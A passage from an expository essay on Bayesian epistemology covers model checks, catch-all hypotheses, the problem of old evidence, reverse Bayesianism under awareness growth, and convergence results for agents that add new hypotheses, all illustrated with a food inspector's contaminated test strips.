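Every long sequence of tosses is improbable, even under the true hypothesis. A commenter on *G.A. Barnard*, a post that reprints Barnard's exchange with Savage and Lindley, points out that hypotheses would be far too easy to reject if giving the data a low probability were enough to reject them. The agent therefore has to choose a test statistic, such as the number of heads or the log loss, and check whether its value is extreme.

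The agent has to choose a check before seeing the data, or at least not tailor it to them. Otherwise it could count how many tosses match the sequence that occurred, which is much like using the sure-thing hypothesis. Running many checks causes a milder version of this problem, even if none is tailored to the data. If the hypotheses are true and each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 64%.

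An agent that runs only a few checks may miss a misfit that those checks don't test for. For example, if the inspector uses the model with an unknown infection rate, both predictive checks pass. Five positives were fairly probable under that model, and after updating, the probability of another five is about 0.55. The strips are still contaminated, but no statistic calculated from these results could distinguish contaminated strips from a kitchen that infects every dish.

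The agent also can't learn from a failed check alone what to believe instead. Five positives might come from contaminated strips, a single bad ingredient in every dish, or a kitchen much worse than careless. The same contributor to the discussion of Barnard's exchange adds that a failed test lets us call a hypothesis inadequate, but not infer a rival just because it would have passed, since many others would have too.

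### Is a check a comparison in disguise?

Many Bayesians reply that a check is an informal comparison with alternatives that nobody has stated. This would explain why we choose some statistics over others. An ordinary-looking sequence of 100 tosses alarms nobody, because no plausible alternative would have predicted that particular sequence. Five positive dishes are alarming because we can easily imagine something that would produce many positives. And anyone who expects all the explicit hypotheses to score badly if "something else" is true already has an opinion about what "something else" predicts.

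The inspector can turn this into a calculation. Suppose she decides in advance to raise an alarm if both hypotheses have a loss more than three standard deviations above expectation, which happens when at least four of the five dishes test positive. If one of her two hypotheses is true, and each is equally probable, the chance of an alarm is about 0.0034. She gives the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and guesses that it would raise the alarm one time in ten. After an alarm, the catch-all's probability is

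0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0034) ≈ 0.23.

For this, she only has to say how often the alarm would go off if both hypotheses were false. A full likelihood would require a probability for each of the 32 results. But she still has to guess how often the alarm would go off, and the catch-all's final probability depends heavily on that guess. It is about 3% if she guesses one time in a hundred, and about 60% if she guesses one time in two.

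The reply is right about where good test statistics come from. It is less convincing as a claim that checks are really updates, because the inspector can run the check without any of these guesses and before she has thought of contamination. Another contributor to that discussion rejects the catch-all and treats a model's completeness as a provisional assumption that the data may refute. On that approach, the inspector assigns no probability to "something else". She assumes that her two hypotheses are enough until a check fails, and then looks for what she has overlooked.

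## What probability should a newly conceived hypothesis receive?

After the check fails, the inspector looks for what she has overlooked and realizes that the strips may be contaminated. She now needs a probability for this third hypothesis. Conditionalization can't provide one, because the probabilities of her two hypotheses about the kitchen already add up to 1. Philosophers of science call this the problem of new theories. Economists and epistemologists discuss it as awareness growth, which means thinking of a possibility one had not considered before.

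A related difficulty is that the five positive tests are her only reason for suspecting the strips, but she had already updated on those tests before the suspicion occurred to her.

### Evidence the agent already has

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised both difficulties in 1980. Suppose an agent is already certain of E, so that P(E) = 1. Then P(E | H) is also 1 for any hypothesis H with a positive prior, and Bayes' theorem gives

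P(H | E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H).

Old evidence therefore can't raise the probability of anything. Yet scientists often count it in favour of a new theory. In 1915 Einstein used general relativity to explain why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the difference for more than fifty years, but physicists still took it as strong support for general relativity.

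One reply is that an ideal Bayesian would have thought of every theory in advance. According to Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories*, Glymour expected this reply and answered that it gives up on explaining how scientists argue, even at their best. He also held that a theory explains its evidence, which is more than making it highly probable. For a Bayesian, the theory of relativity is the same hypothesis as a complete table of its predictions, but no physicist would accept the table as a substitute.

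In 1983 Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested that the agent does learn something new, that the theory implies the old evidence, and can update on that discovery. Wenmackers and Romeijn sympathize with this approach but object that a recent version of it requires the new theory to be among the agent's propositions already. The inspector had no proposition about contaminated strips, and the old evidence cannot raise the probability of one until she has added it and given it some probability.

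### Shaving off

Abner Shimony addressed this question in 1970 as part of a view he called tempered personalism. Personalists treat probabilities as a person's own degrees of belief. Shimony added the requirement that scientists keep an open mind, which they express by including a catch-all hypothesis, though he advised against giving it a numerical probability.

In 1992 the philosopher John Earman described how a new theory could draw on the catch-all. The agent shaves off part of the catch-all's probability and gives it to the new theory, while the older theories keep what they had. Suppose the inspector started with 0.495 on each kind of kitchen and 0.01 on the catch-all, and now gives half of that 0.01 to contaminated strips. Five positive tests were certain if the strips were contaminated, so contamination is now about 32 times as probable as a careless kitchen:

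0.005 × 1 / (0.495 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 32.

Earman himself was dissatisfied with this, first because later theories get smaller and smaller priors. If each new theory takes half of what is left in the catch-all, the tenth gets about one in 100,000 and the twentieth about one in 100 million. The tenth would need evidence about 50,000 times as probable under it as under the careless-kitchen hypothesis for the two to become equally probable. Other ways of dividing the catch-all only delay the problem, because all future hypotheses together can never have more than the original 0.01. Strong evidence can make up for a low prior, but it seems arbitrary to give a theory a lower prior just because somebody thought of it later.

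His other complaint was that shaving off doesn't describe scientific revolutions. Some new theories spell out a possibility already within the agent's range, but others change the range itself, including what counts as an observation. The inspector's case is a small example. Because she trusted her strips, she might have recorded her evidence as "five infected dishes". That description is wrong if the strips are contaminated, since a bad strip doesn't infect the food. She has to go back to "five positive strips" before she can say that contamination made her evidence certain. Wenmackers and Romeijn notice this change in her evidence, but say that their proposal does not cover changes to the set of possible observations.

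One might restrict Bayesian reasoning to the periods between revolutions, which the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science. Aronowitz quotes Earman's answer that if moving probability from the catch-all to a new hypothesis always counts as a revolution, then revolutions occur with "monotonous frequency", and Bayesians have hardly any science left to describe.

### Leaving the catch-all without a number

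Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with Shimony that the catch-all should have no definite probability, and they work out two ways of doing without one.

In the version they call vocal, the agent writes symbols where the numbers are missing. Let τ be the prior of the catch-all and x its likelihood for five positive tests. The two kitchen hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ equally, so the marginal probability of the evidence is

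½(1 − τ) × 10⁻¹⁰ + ½(1 − τ) × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ + τ × x.

The inspector can't calculate this, so she has no posterior for either kitchen. She still has the ratio between them, as she would under Salmon's proposal to compare only the explicit hypotheses.

When she thinks of contamination, she splits τ into a prior for contaminated strips and a smaller unknown remainder, τ′. She sets the new prior retroactively, as though she had held it before she tested any dishes, and then applies Bayes' theorem to the five positive tests. If she gives all three explicit hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips end up

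1 / (3.2 × 10⁻⁴) = 3,125

times as probable as the careless kitchen. The table gives her probabilities on the assumption that one of the hypotheses on her list is true.

| Hypothesis | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen, working strips | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000001 |
| Careless kitchen, working strips | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Contaminated strips | not on the list | 0.9997 |

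No new dish arrives between the two columns. The careless-kitchen hypothesis loses almost all its support because the inspector has thought of a new hypothesis, which the old evidence strongly favours. This is how Wenmackers and Romeijn answer Glymour: whether evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rivals the agent compares it with, so adding a hypothesis can change what the old evidence supports.

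The silent version drops the symbols. Every probability is conditional on the current list, and the catch-all doesn't appear. When the agent thinks of a new hypothesis, she directly assigns it a posterior, r, and multiplies the other posteriors by 1 − r. This is easier, but too permissive. The inspector could give the contaminated-strips hypothesis a posterior of 0.9 or 0.1, and the procedure would not require her to consult the five positive tests.

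Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid. The agent stays silent about the catch-all as long as its list of hypotheses seems adequate. When it adds a hypothesis, it switches to the vocal version, sets a retroactive prior and goes through the old evidence again. It then returns to the silent version until it doubts the list again. Their model does not cover the decision to add a hypothesis, though they suggest that evidence with a very low likelihood under every explicit hypothesis could prompt it.

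Wenmackers and Romeijn also argue that Earman's complaint about shrinking priors doesn't affect them, because a catch-all with no definite probability can't run low. That is true, but equal priors are possible only if τ was more than one third. The old hypotheses keep ½(1 − τ) each, so contaminated strips must also get ½(1 − τ), and this has to come out of τ. An inspector who had reserved 0.01 for "something else" could not have given the new hypothesis an equal share without taking probability from the others. They suggest imagining τ as extremely close to 1, which leaves plenty for new hypotheses. The agent is then radically sceptical of all its theories but can still tell which of them the evidence favours.

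### What the inspector may conclude

This procedure leaves the agent with only conditional beliefs. The inspector may say that the strips are almost certainly contaminated if one of her three hypotheses is true, but she may not drop the condition. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, and their position is close to what Lindley told Barnard in 1962. The limitation is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know which theory is ahead. For an inspector who has to decide whether to close a restaurant, the procedure has the same drawback as Salmon's ratios. Romanovskiy prefers this proposal to other uses of the catch-all but finds no good argument that an agent must always include one.

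The figure of 3,125 also depends on the equal priors. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that an agent can base a retroactive prior on objective information, such as how often something happens. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that one box of strips in 10,000 is contaminated. With that as the prior, and the rest divided equally between the two kitchens, the ratio of contaminated strips to a careless kitchen after five positives is

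0.0001 / (0.49995 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.63.

Contamination then has a probability of about 38%, and the careless kitchen is still more probable. A sixth positive test would raise contamination to about 76%. The tests favor the new hypothesis under either prior, but only equal priors make it nearly certain after five dishes, and the inspector has no reason to think that bad strips are as common as careless kitchens.

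### Keeping the old ratios

The procedures for vocal and silent agents both leave the ratios between the old hypotheses alone. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø made this a general rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a person who chooses between actions and becomes aware of new actions or consequences. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities the person had already considered, with positive probabilities, the rule requires that

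P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

The name comes from a comparison with conditionalization, in which the agent removes some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Here the agent adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the existing ones in proportion.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Somebody gives a probability of 0.4 to cold rain tomorrow and 0.1 to cold snow, then realizes that it might be misty instead. If they give mist a probability of 0.2, they multiply the others by 0.8, so cold rain drops to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08. Cold rain is still four times as probable as cold snow. This seems right, since thinking of mist is no reason to change their relative probabilities.

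The rule doesn't determine how probable mist should be, since a probability of 0.01 would satisfy it just as well as 0.9. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, make the same point about Karni and Vierø's model and narrow the choice with an additional assumption. So even if reverse Bayesianism is correct, it only settles what should happen to the old hypotheses.

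### When the ratios should change

A new hypothesis can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone whose partner claims to be working late. The person sees their partner enter the house of their own best friend, and concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then somebody suggests that the pair might be planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less probable relative to warm friendship, because warm friends might well plan a party together. It seems rational to change the ratio between the two old hypotheses in this way.

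Mahtani gives two examples that have the same formal structure but call for different answers. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give equal probabilities to Bob and the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

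The table shows a natural response to each. The exact shares for the new possibilities are only illustrative.

| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A tenant is singing | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bob is singing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The other tenant is singing | not considered | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails with a lion | 1/2 | 0.4 |
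| Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.1 |

In the flat example, the probability ratio of the landlord to Bob stays the same, but the ratio of the landlord to "a tenant" changes. In the coin example, the ratio of heads to tails stays the same, but the ratio of heads to the lion changes. Reverse Bayesianism would preserve all four ratios. In the flat example, this would keep both Bob and "a tenant" at one half, which leaves zero for the other tenant, so the agent could never believe the new possibility even after thinking of it.

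Steele and Stefánsson proposed limiting the rule to pairs of possibilities that the new one has no bearing on. Mahtani replies that this fails for the coin. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the limited rule keeps them equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and the lion each drop to 0.4, and tails rises to 0.6. But learning about an engraving is no reason to think tails more likely. Since the agent's earlier probabilities don't distinguish the two cases, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can give the right answer in both.

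The same problem arises in the food inspector's case if we ask about the kitchen instead of the strips. Before she thought of contamination, she considered a careless kitchen about three million times as probable as a clean one. If the strips are contaminated, her tests give no information about the kitchen, and a clean one is again as probable as a careless one. With equal priors on the three hypotheses, contamination has a probability of 0.9997, so her overall probability for a clean kitchen is just under one half. Wenmackers and Romeijn's procedure preserves the original ratio only between a careless kitchen with working strips and a clean kitchen with working strips.

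### Can the rule be saved?

Defenders of the rule could say that "clean kitchen" meant "clean kitchen with working strips" all along, so the inspector now has a new proposition and the ratio between the old ones is intact. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply to their own examples and reject it as ad hoc. If an agent's old propositions change their identity whenever it has a relevant new idea, the rule can never fail, but it hardly constrains the beliefs we care about.

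In another reply, the agent first makes room for the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then revises those ratios by ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps for the agent to learn from. The objection is a good one in the surprise party case, where the suggestion alone changes the ratio. It is less persuasive for the inspector, who has evidence to reconsider. She gets the right answer if she restores her original priors, adds contamination while keeping the two kitchens equally probable, and then updates on the five positives. This suggests applying the rule to the probabilities the agent had *before* the evidence, as the vocal procedure allows. But going back to the priors doesn't help with Mahtani's flat, where the ratio of landlord to tenant should change as soon as the agent thinks of another tenant.

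Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be sound for limited problems, such as choosing between scientific theories that exclude one another, but deny that it is a general requirement of rationality. In their view, an agent whose awareness grows replaces its whole space of possibilities, and there is no general way to separate the beliefs this affects from those it does not. Aronowitz remarks that this account allows so many kinds of change that it is hard to say what would count against it.

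Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, treats Mahtani's examples as a reason to separate two tasks. An agent must first revise its set of possibilities, then extend its probabilities to the new set. He argues that we need a theory of the first task before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. In the flat example, someone has to decide whether the newcomer is a third suspect alongside Bob and the landlord or a subdivision of "a tenant". Romanovskiy also gives up the claim that reverse Bayesianism holds without exception, but keeps it as part of a general procedure for revising beliefs.

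Economists have loosened the rule as well. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to reduce the probability of some old possibilities to zero, as when a new finding shows that something people had taken seriously can't happen. Schipper (2025), in a preliminary note, considers an agent that has several candidate priors, with a degree of confidence in each, and uses the one it trusts most. When its awareness grows, it applies reverse Bayesianism to every candidate and to its confidence in them, and it may then trust a different candidate most. An outside observer would see the old ratios change, even though the agent had followed the rule throughout. Schipper thinks this may suit experiences and ideas that transform a person's outlook. However, the agent can switch only to a prior that was already among its candidates.

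Mahtani looks for the missing information in attitudes the agent already had. Suppose you discover that there is another tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if Bob and the landlord are close friends whose small flat you know well. You hadn't consciously considered another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from something else in your mind, such as how you would have bet if asked. When new evidence brings such a possibility to mind, it may be enough to conditionalize these unspoken probabilities on the evidence in the ordinary way.

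This is plausible for many everyday cases, and perhaps for the inspector. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention that she may have known of earlier cases of contaminated equipment and set them aside as irrelevant. If so, her actual prior for contamination was never zero, even though her two-hypothesis model set it to zero. But Mahtani does not try to explain radically new concepts. Nineteenth-century physicists probably had no unspoken betting rate for general relativity, since it is hard to see what would have determined one.

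### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent that sets a prior after seeing the data can easily use those data twice. The five positive tests made the inspector think of contamination, and contamination has a likelihood of 1 because it would make those results certain. Using the tests in both ways isn't a mistake in itself, since the origin of a hypothesis doesn't change how probable it makes the evidence. A detective may suspect the butler because of the fingerprints and then cite the same fingerprints as evidence against him.

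It is a mistake to let the data influence the prior as well, because they are then counted twice. Suppose that one box in 10,000 is contaminated, so that the inspector's correct probability after five positives is 38%. If she uses 38% as her prior and then updates on the same five positives, she multiplies the odds by 3,125 a second time and ends up at 99.95%. In practice the error would be harder to spot, because she would have no record of her earlier opinion and would have to guess what she would have thought before the tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn see no great problem in setting priors afterwards, and point to base rates as a safeguard. They also observe that an agent using the silent version could choose the posterior it wants and work out what the prior must have been, in which case the prior would not constrain the posterior.

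Data can also shape the content of the hypothesis. Suppose the first four strips had turned positive and the fifth negative. The inspector might then propose that faulty strips turn positive 80% of the time, whatever is on the plate. Her results would then have a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.082. But she chose 80% because it fits, and would have chosen another figure for different results. If she had spread her belief evenly over every rate from 0 to 1 beforehand, the average likelihood would have been 1/30, or about 0.033. By giving the whole prior for "faulty strips" to the rate that fits best, she overstates the support for it by a factor of about 2.5. With 80 positives in 100 tests, the factor would be about 10, and it grows as the hypothesis gets more adjustable parts. The extreme case is the sure-thing hypothesis, which says that exactly the observed results were certain to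 occur.

"The strips are contaminated and always turn positive" is much less adjustable, so the inspector has less to correct for. But no general formula exists for the correction, since it depends on which other hypotheses she would have invented if the results had been different. Aronowitz suggests that a new theory's probability should depend partly on its origin. Kepler built up a physical theory in stages by analogy, while other theories come from a whim or pure chance. Bayesians don't usually treat the invention of theories as part of rationality, so their framework may be unable to settle the matter alone. In one approach she describes, from Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, the thinker uses knowledge of what theories in general are like, such as whether they group things by cause or by features, to generate and weigh new ones. That would limit the choice of priors, but the thinker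 needs the general knowledge first.

A simpler option is for the inspector to try a fresh strip from the same box on a clean plate. The result played no part in suggesting the hypothesis, and it would settle the question of contamination regardless of whether her retroactive prior was one third or one in 10,000.

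## Does an agent that admits new hypotheses still find the truth?

If the fresh strip turns positive on the clean plate, the inspector has probably found the true hypothesis. But she can't be certain, and her colleagues may keep suggesting others, such as a bad batch of eggs or a mislabelled box of strips. Each one she adds takes some probability from the hypotheses already on her list, including the true one.

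A standard Bayesian agent that starts with the true hypothesis on its list merges with the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether the same holds for an agent that adds hypotheses by Wenmackers and Romeijn's procedures. If someone states the true hypothesis and the agent gives it positive probability, will the agent's forecasts of the next outcome approach the true probabilities, even if new hypotheses keep arriving? Sterkenburg and de Heide assume that the hypotheses come from outside and that the agent must admit every one.

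An agent that admits new hypotheses still finds the truth if only finitely many new hypotheses arrive. After the last one, the agent has a fixed list that includes the truth, so it is a standard Bayesian from then on and merges strongly. This holds even if the agent doesn't know that the last one has arrived.

But nobody can count on the suggestions stopping, because the people who make them don't know that the truth is already on the list. Sterkenburg and de Heide concede that a sensible investigator would look for new hypotheses only when the old ones fit badly. Even so, an agent may be stuck with poor hypotheses if it is slow to admit new ones, and will let in false ones if it is quick. They therefore study the hardest case, an endless stream of false new hypotheses.

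### Newcomers with too large a share

In the silent procedure, the agent directly chooses a posterior for each new hypothesis and scales down the posteriors of the others. Suppose each symbol in a sequence is a 1 with probability 9/10, and the agent already has this hypothesis. New hypotheses keep arriving, and under each of them the next symbol is certain to be 0. The agent gives each one a posterior of 0.2 when it arrives.

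Even if the rest of the agent's belief has settled on the truth, its probability for a 0 is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28,

although the true probability is 0.1. Nine times out of ten, the next symbol is a 1 and refutes the newcomer. But another soon arrives and the same thing happens again, so the forecasts never converge. Sterkenburg and de Heide use posteriors above 1/10, which make the proof immediate, since the newcomer alone then pushes the forecast above 0.1. Any fixed share would have the same effect on an agent that had otherwise settled on the truth.

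It doesn't help if the agent instead chooses a prior for each new hypothesis and calculates the posterior from the old data, because the silent procedure puts no limit on the prior either. This may even make things worse, since people usually design new hypotheses to fit the data they already have. If a new hypothesis gives probability 1 to the first ten symbols, a prior of one in 200 is typically enough for a posterior above 1/10. If it gives probability 1 to the first hundred, a prior of one in a quadrillion is typically enough.

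### Newcomers that fit the past perfectly

The hybrid procedure limits the priors, because each newcomer's prior must be taken from the catch-all's prior. To make this limit effective, Sterkenburg and de Heide give the catch-all a definite prior. If its prior could be as close to 1 as the agent liked, as Wenmackers and Romeijn suggested, the agent could again give newcomers as much prior probability as it wanted.

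Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent starts with a prior of 1/2 on that hypothesis and 1/2 on the catch-all. Each new hypothesis takes half of the catch-all's remaining prior, so the first gets 1/4, the second gets 1/8, and so on. Each new hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the exact sequence of tosses seen before it was added, probability 0.9 to a 0 on the next toss, and probability 1/2 to each outcome on every toss after that.

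The first newcomer arrives after seven tosses. A fair coin had a probability of 1/128 of producing them, so the odds of the newcomer against the fair coin are

(1/4 × 1) / (1/2 × 1/128) = 64.

The agent is now more than 98% sure of the newcomer and gives a 0 a probability of 0.89. After the next toss, every hypothesis on the list treats the coin as fair, so the agent's forecasts return to one half. But each further toss halves the probability that these hypotheses give to the whole record, while the next newcomer fits the record perfectly. Waiting one extra toss before adding the second newcomer makes up for its prior being half the first one's. With gaps of 7, 8, 9 and more tosses, every newcomer dominates when it arrives and raises the agent's probability for a 0 to at least 0.89.

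Longer gaps make these errors rarer, but the gaps don't have to grow in this example. Gaps of seven tosses throughout would also work, because each new hypothesis has only one serious competitor, the previous one, whose prior is just twice as large. The agent would then keep getting about one forecast in seven badly wrong forever.

Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that new theories keep accumulating too much probability here, which is the opposite of Earman's worry about shrinking priors.

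### Why a fixed prior on the truth doesn't help

The fair coin keeps its prior of 1/2 throughout, because new hypotheses take their prior probability only from the catch-all. But when the third new hypothesis arrives, after 24 tosses, the odds against the fair coin are about two million to one, even though its prior looks like a grain of truth, which should guarantee merging.

The theorem about a grain of truth applies to an agent that makes all its forecasts from a single prior, fixed before the data arrive. This agent changes its prior after seeing the data. When it admits the third newcomer, it calculates as though it had always given a prior of 1/16 to a hypothesis under which exactly those 24 tosses had to occur. No fixed prior could do this for every possible sequence of 24 tosses, because there are about 17 million of them and at most 16 can each have a probability of 1/16.

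To tell whether the agent really holds a grain of truth, we have to look at the forecasts it made. Multiplying these together gives a probability for any run of data. These probabilities define a single distribution, which Sterkenburg and de Heide call the completed agent measure. If this distribution holds a grain of truth, the forecasts approach the true probabilities.

The agent in the example does not find the truth. Forecasting a 0 with probability 0.89 when the true probability is 0.5 adds about half a nat of log loss on average. The agent incurs this extra loss each time a new hypothesis arrives, so the total grows without limit. If its prior had contained a real grain of truth, with probability one half on the true hypothesis, the total would have stayed below ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

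### Giving newcomers no credit for the past

Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking procedure keeps the limited catch-all but changes how the agent treats old data. When a newcomer H arrives, the agent sets H's likelihood for the data so far equal to the probability that the agent's own forecasts gave them. Call this P(E). Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | E) = P(E) × P(H) / P(E) = P(H),

so the newcomer enters with a posterior equal to its prior. (Both are conditional on the enlarged list.) From then on, the agent updates it in the usual way.

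The idea comes from research on online learning, in which a learner combines the forecasts of several "experts". Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, consider experts who sometimes abstain. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, apply the "abstention trick" to experts who join later. The trick assigns an absent expert the learner's own forecast. That forecast is an average over all the experts, including the absent one, but the learner can calculate it by averaging over only those present. Suppose three experts have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is absent. If the other two give rain probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their weighted average is 0.36/0.8, or 0.45. Giving the absent expert a forecast of 0.45 leaves the overall average at 0.45.

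In the coin example, the first new hypothesis has a prior of 1/4, which brings the total for the two listed hypotheses to 3/4. It therefore enters with probability 1/3, however well it fits the first seven tosses. The second new hypothesis enters at 1/7 and the third at 1/15.

| Newcomer | Tosses seen before it arrives | Prior taken from the catch-all | Probability of a 0 on the next toss, hybrid procedure | Probability of a 0 on the next toss, forward-looking procedure |
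|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 1/4 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Second | 15 | 1/8 | 0.89 or 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Third | 24 | 1/16 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Tenth | 115 | 1/2048 | 0.90 | 0.5002 |

When the agent adds a new hypothesis with posterior p, it multiplies the posterior of every older hypothesis by 1 − p. For the first three new hypotheses these factors are 2/3, 6/7 and 14/15, and their product is 8/15. The product never falls below 1/2, however many hypotheses are added, because the catch-all started with only half the prior. The agent's actual forecasts therefore give any run of tosses at least half the probability that the fair coin gives it, so the total extra loss is at most ln 2.

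The general proof works the same way. If τ is the catch-all's prior just after somebody states the true hypothesis, the product of all later factors is at least 1 − τ. From that point on, the completed agent measure therefore contains a grain of truth of at least (1 − τ) times the true hypothesis's posterior when it entered.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once someone has stated the true hypothesis, the forward-looking agent's forecasts of the next outcome approach the true probabilities. This happens with probability 1 under the true hypothesis, whatever other hypotheses arrive and whatever priors the agent gives them within the catch-all's limit.

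The theorem covers only weak merging. The completed agent measure merges strongly, but it includes the effects of hypotheses that have not arrived yet, while an agent considering an event a hundred tosses away can use only the hypotheses it has now. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the agent's opinions about distant events also approach the truth, but they have not proved this, even for events a fixed number of steps ahead.

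"With true probability 1" also allows for exceptional sequences on which the forecasts don't converge. The exceptions depend on the rule that determines which hypotheses arrive, and with what priors, after each possible run of data. No theorem could use the same exceptions for every rule, because for any sequence of fair tosses, somebody might propose a hypothesis that predicts exactly that sequence with certainty. An agent watching the sequence would then come to forecast each toss with near certainty instead of probability one half. Standard Bayesian agents have a similar problem. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a list of hypotheses, including the fair coin, such that for every infinite sequence, some prior that gives every hypothesis on the list positive probability makes the forecasts fail to converge.

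One might object that the theorem treats future scientific ideas as though a rule had fixed them in advance, when an open-minded agent was meant to handle ideas that nobody can foresee. Sterkenburg and de Heide admit this tension but doubt that the mathematics commits them to such a view. The bound on total loss is less vulnerable to the objection because it holds for every sequence and every order of arrivals.

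The online-learning results don't even require a true hypothesis. For experts who sometimes abstain, Chernov and Vovk show that the learner's log loss on the rounds when an expert makes a forecast exceeds that expert's loss by at most the logarithm of the number of experts. Mourtada and Maillard give a bound that also allows for an unlimited number of newcomers. If an expert joins alone in round s, then by round n the learner's loss since that expert joined exceeds the expert's by at most

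ln s + ln(1 + ln n).

For an expert who joins in round 100, this is about 6.7 nats by round 1,000 and 7.3 nats by round one million.

In this method, a new hypothesis's starting weight depends on when it joins, and the weights need not add up to 1. New hypotheses don't use up the probability of a catch-all, so a late one doesn't start with a tiny prior just because many others came first. However, the bound on the total extra loss keeps growing, although extremely slowly. The average extra loss per round still goes to zero, but the argument for merging no longer applies because it required a fixed limit on the total.

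### Do the inspector's five dishes still count?

Suppose the inspector follows the forward-looking procedure and gives contaminated strips the same prior as each of the two kitchen hypotheses. Contamination starts with probability 1/3, the careless kitchen drops to about 2/3, and the clean kitchen remains negligible. Each further positive dish multiplies the odds of contamination against a careless kitchen by 5, so the odds rise from 1:2 to 5:2 after one dish and 25:2 after two.

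The table compares the two procedures, using both equal priors and the manufacturer's figure of one contaminated box in 10,000.

| Further positive dishes | Equal priors, first five count | Equal priors, forward-looking | Prior of 1/10,000, first five count | Prior of 1/10,000, forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.999997 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.012 |
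| 6 | 0.99999998 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.61 |

With the manufacturer's figure, she needs six more positive dishes before contamination is more likely than not. In effect, she has to repeat her experiment because she only thought of the explanation after doing it.

Sterkenburg and de Heide call their rule "a graceful way of neutralizing the impact of old evidence". It prevents the agent from rewarding a hypothesis for fitting data it was designed to fit, but it also discards relevant evidence. If the strips were contaminated, five positive tests were certain, and the rule replaces that probability of 1 with the inspector's earlier figure of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. An agent that treated general relativity this way in 1915 would have given it no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. The forward-looking procedure therefore gives up Wenmackers and Romeijn's answer to Glymour, that old evidence can support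 a new theory.

Some rules let an agent use old evidence and still be sure to converge. Sterkenburg and de Heide first consider a simpler rule that limits the posteriors of new hypotheses instead of their priors. The posteriors that new hypotheses receive on arrival cannot sum to more than a fixed total, and none can exceed a fixed maximum below 1. The same convergence theorem holds under this rule. They regard the rule as mainly a technical device, because a limited stock of posterior probability has no natural meaning.

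The rule would suit the inspector, however. If she sets the total at 1 and the maximum at 1/2, she can admit contamination at 0.38, the probability she calculates from the manufacturer's figure and her five dishes. This leaves 0.62 for all later newcomers, which together can never add more than 2 nats to her total loss. Under this rule, she could not admit contamination at 0.9997, the probability she got from equal priors.

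How much old evidence an agent should ignore when scoring a new hypothesis depends on how many new hypotheses it expects to add. The inspector will probably consider only a handful of explanations, so the result for finitely many new hypotheses applies to her, and her forecasts will still converge if she counts the five dishes as evidence. A forecaster whose software proposes a new model every night, fitted to all the data so far, has much more reason to judge each model only on data that arrive after it is proposed.

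## Must the truth be partly believed before it can be learned?

The inspector can't learn that the strips are contaminated until that hypothesis has a positive probability, however she treats her first five dishes. The general claim that nobody can learn a truth without already believing it a little conflates four different conditions: that the agent gave the truth positive prior probability, that it lay in the support of the prior, that the agent could already express it, and that the agent had other hypotheses that predict nearly as well.

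The table compares three agents. One has a uniform prior over a coin's bias, one considers only the biases 0.4 and 0.69, and the third is the inspector with her two original hypotheses. Both coins have a bias of exactly 0.7.

| | Uniform prior | Only 0.4 and 0.69 | Inspector with contaminated strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth had positive prior probability | No | No | No |
| Truth lay in the support | Yes | No | No |
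| Agent could express the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent had hypotheses that predict nearly as well | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecasts approach | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.2, when the truth is 1 |

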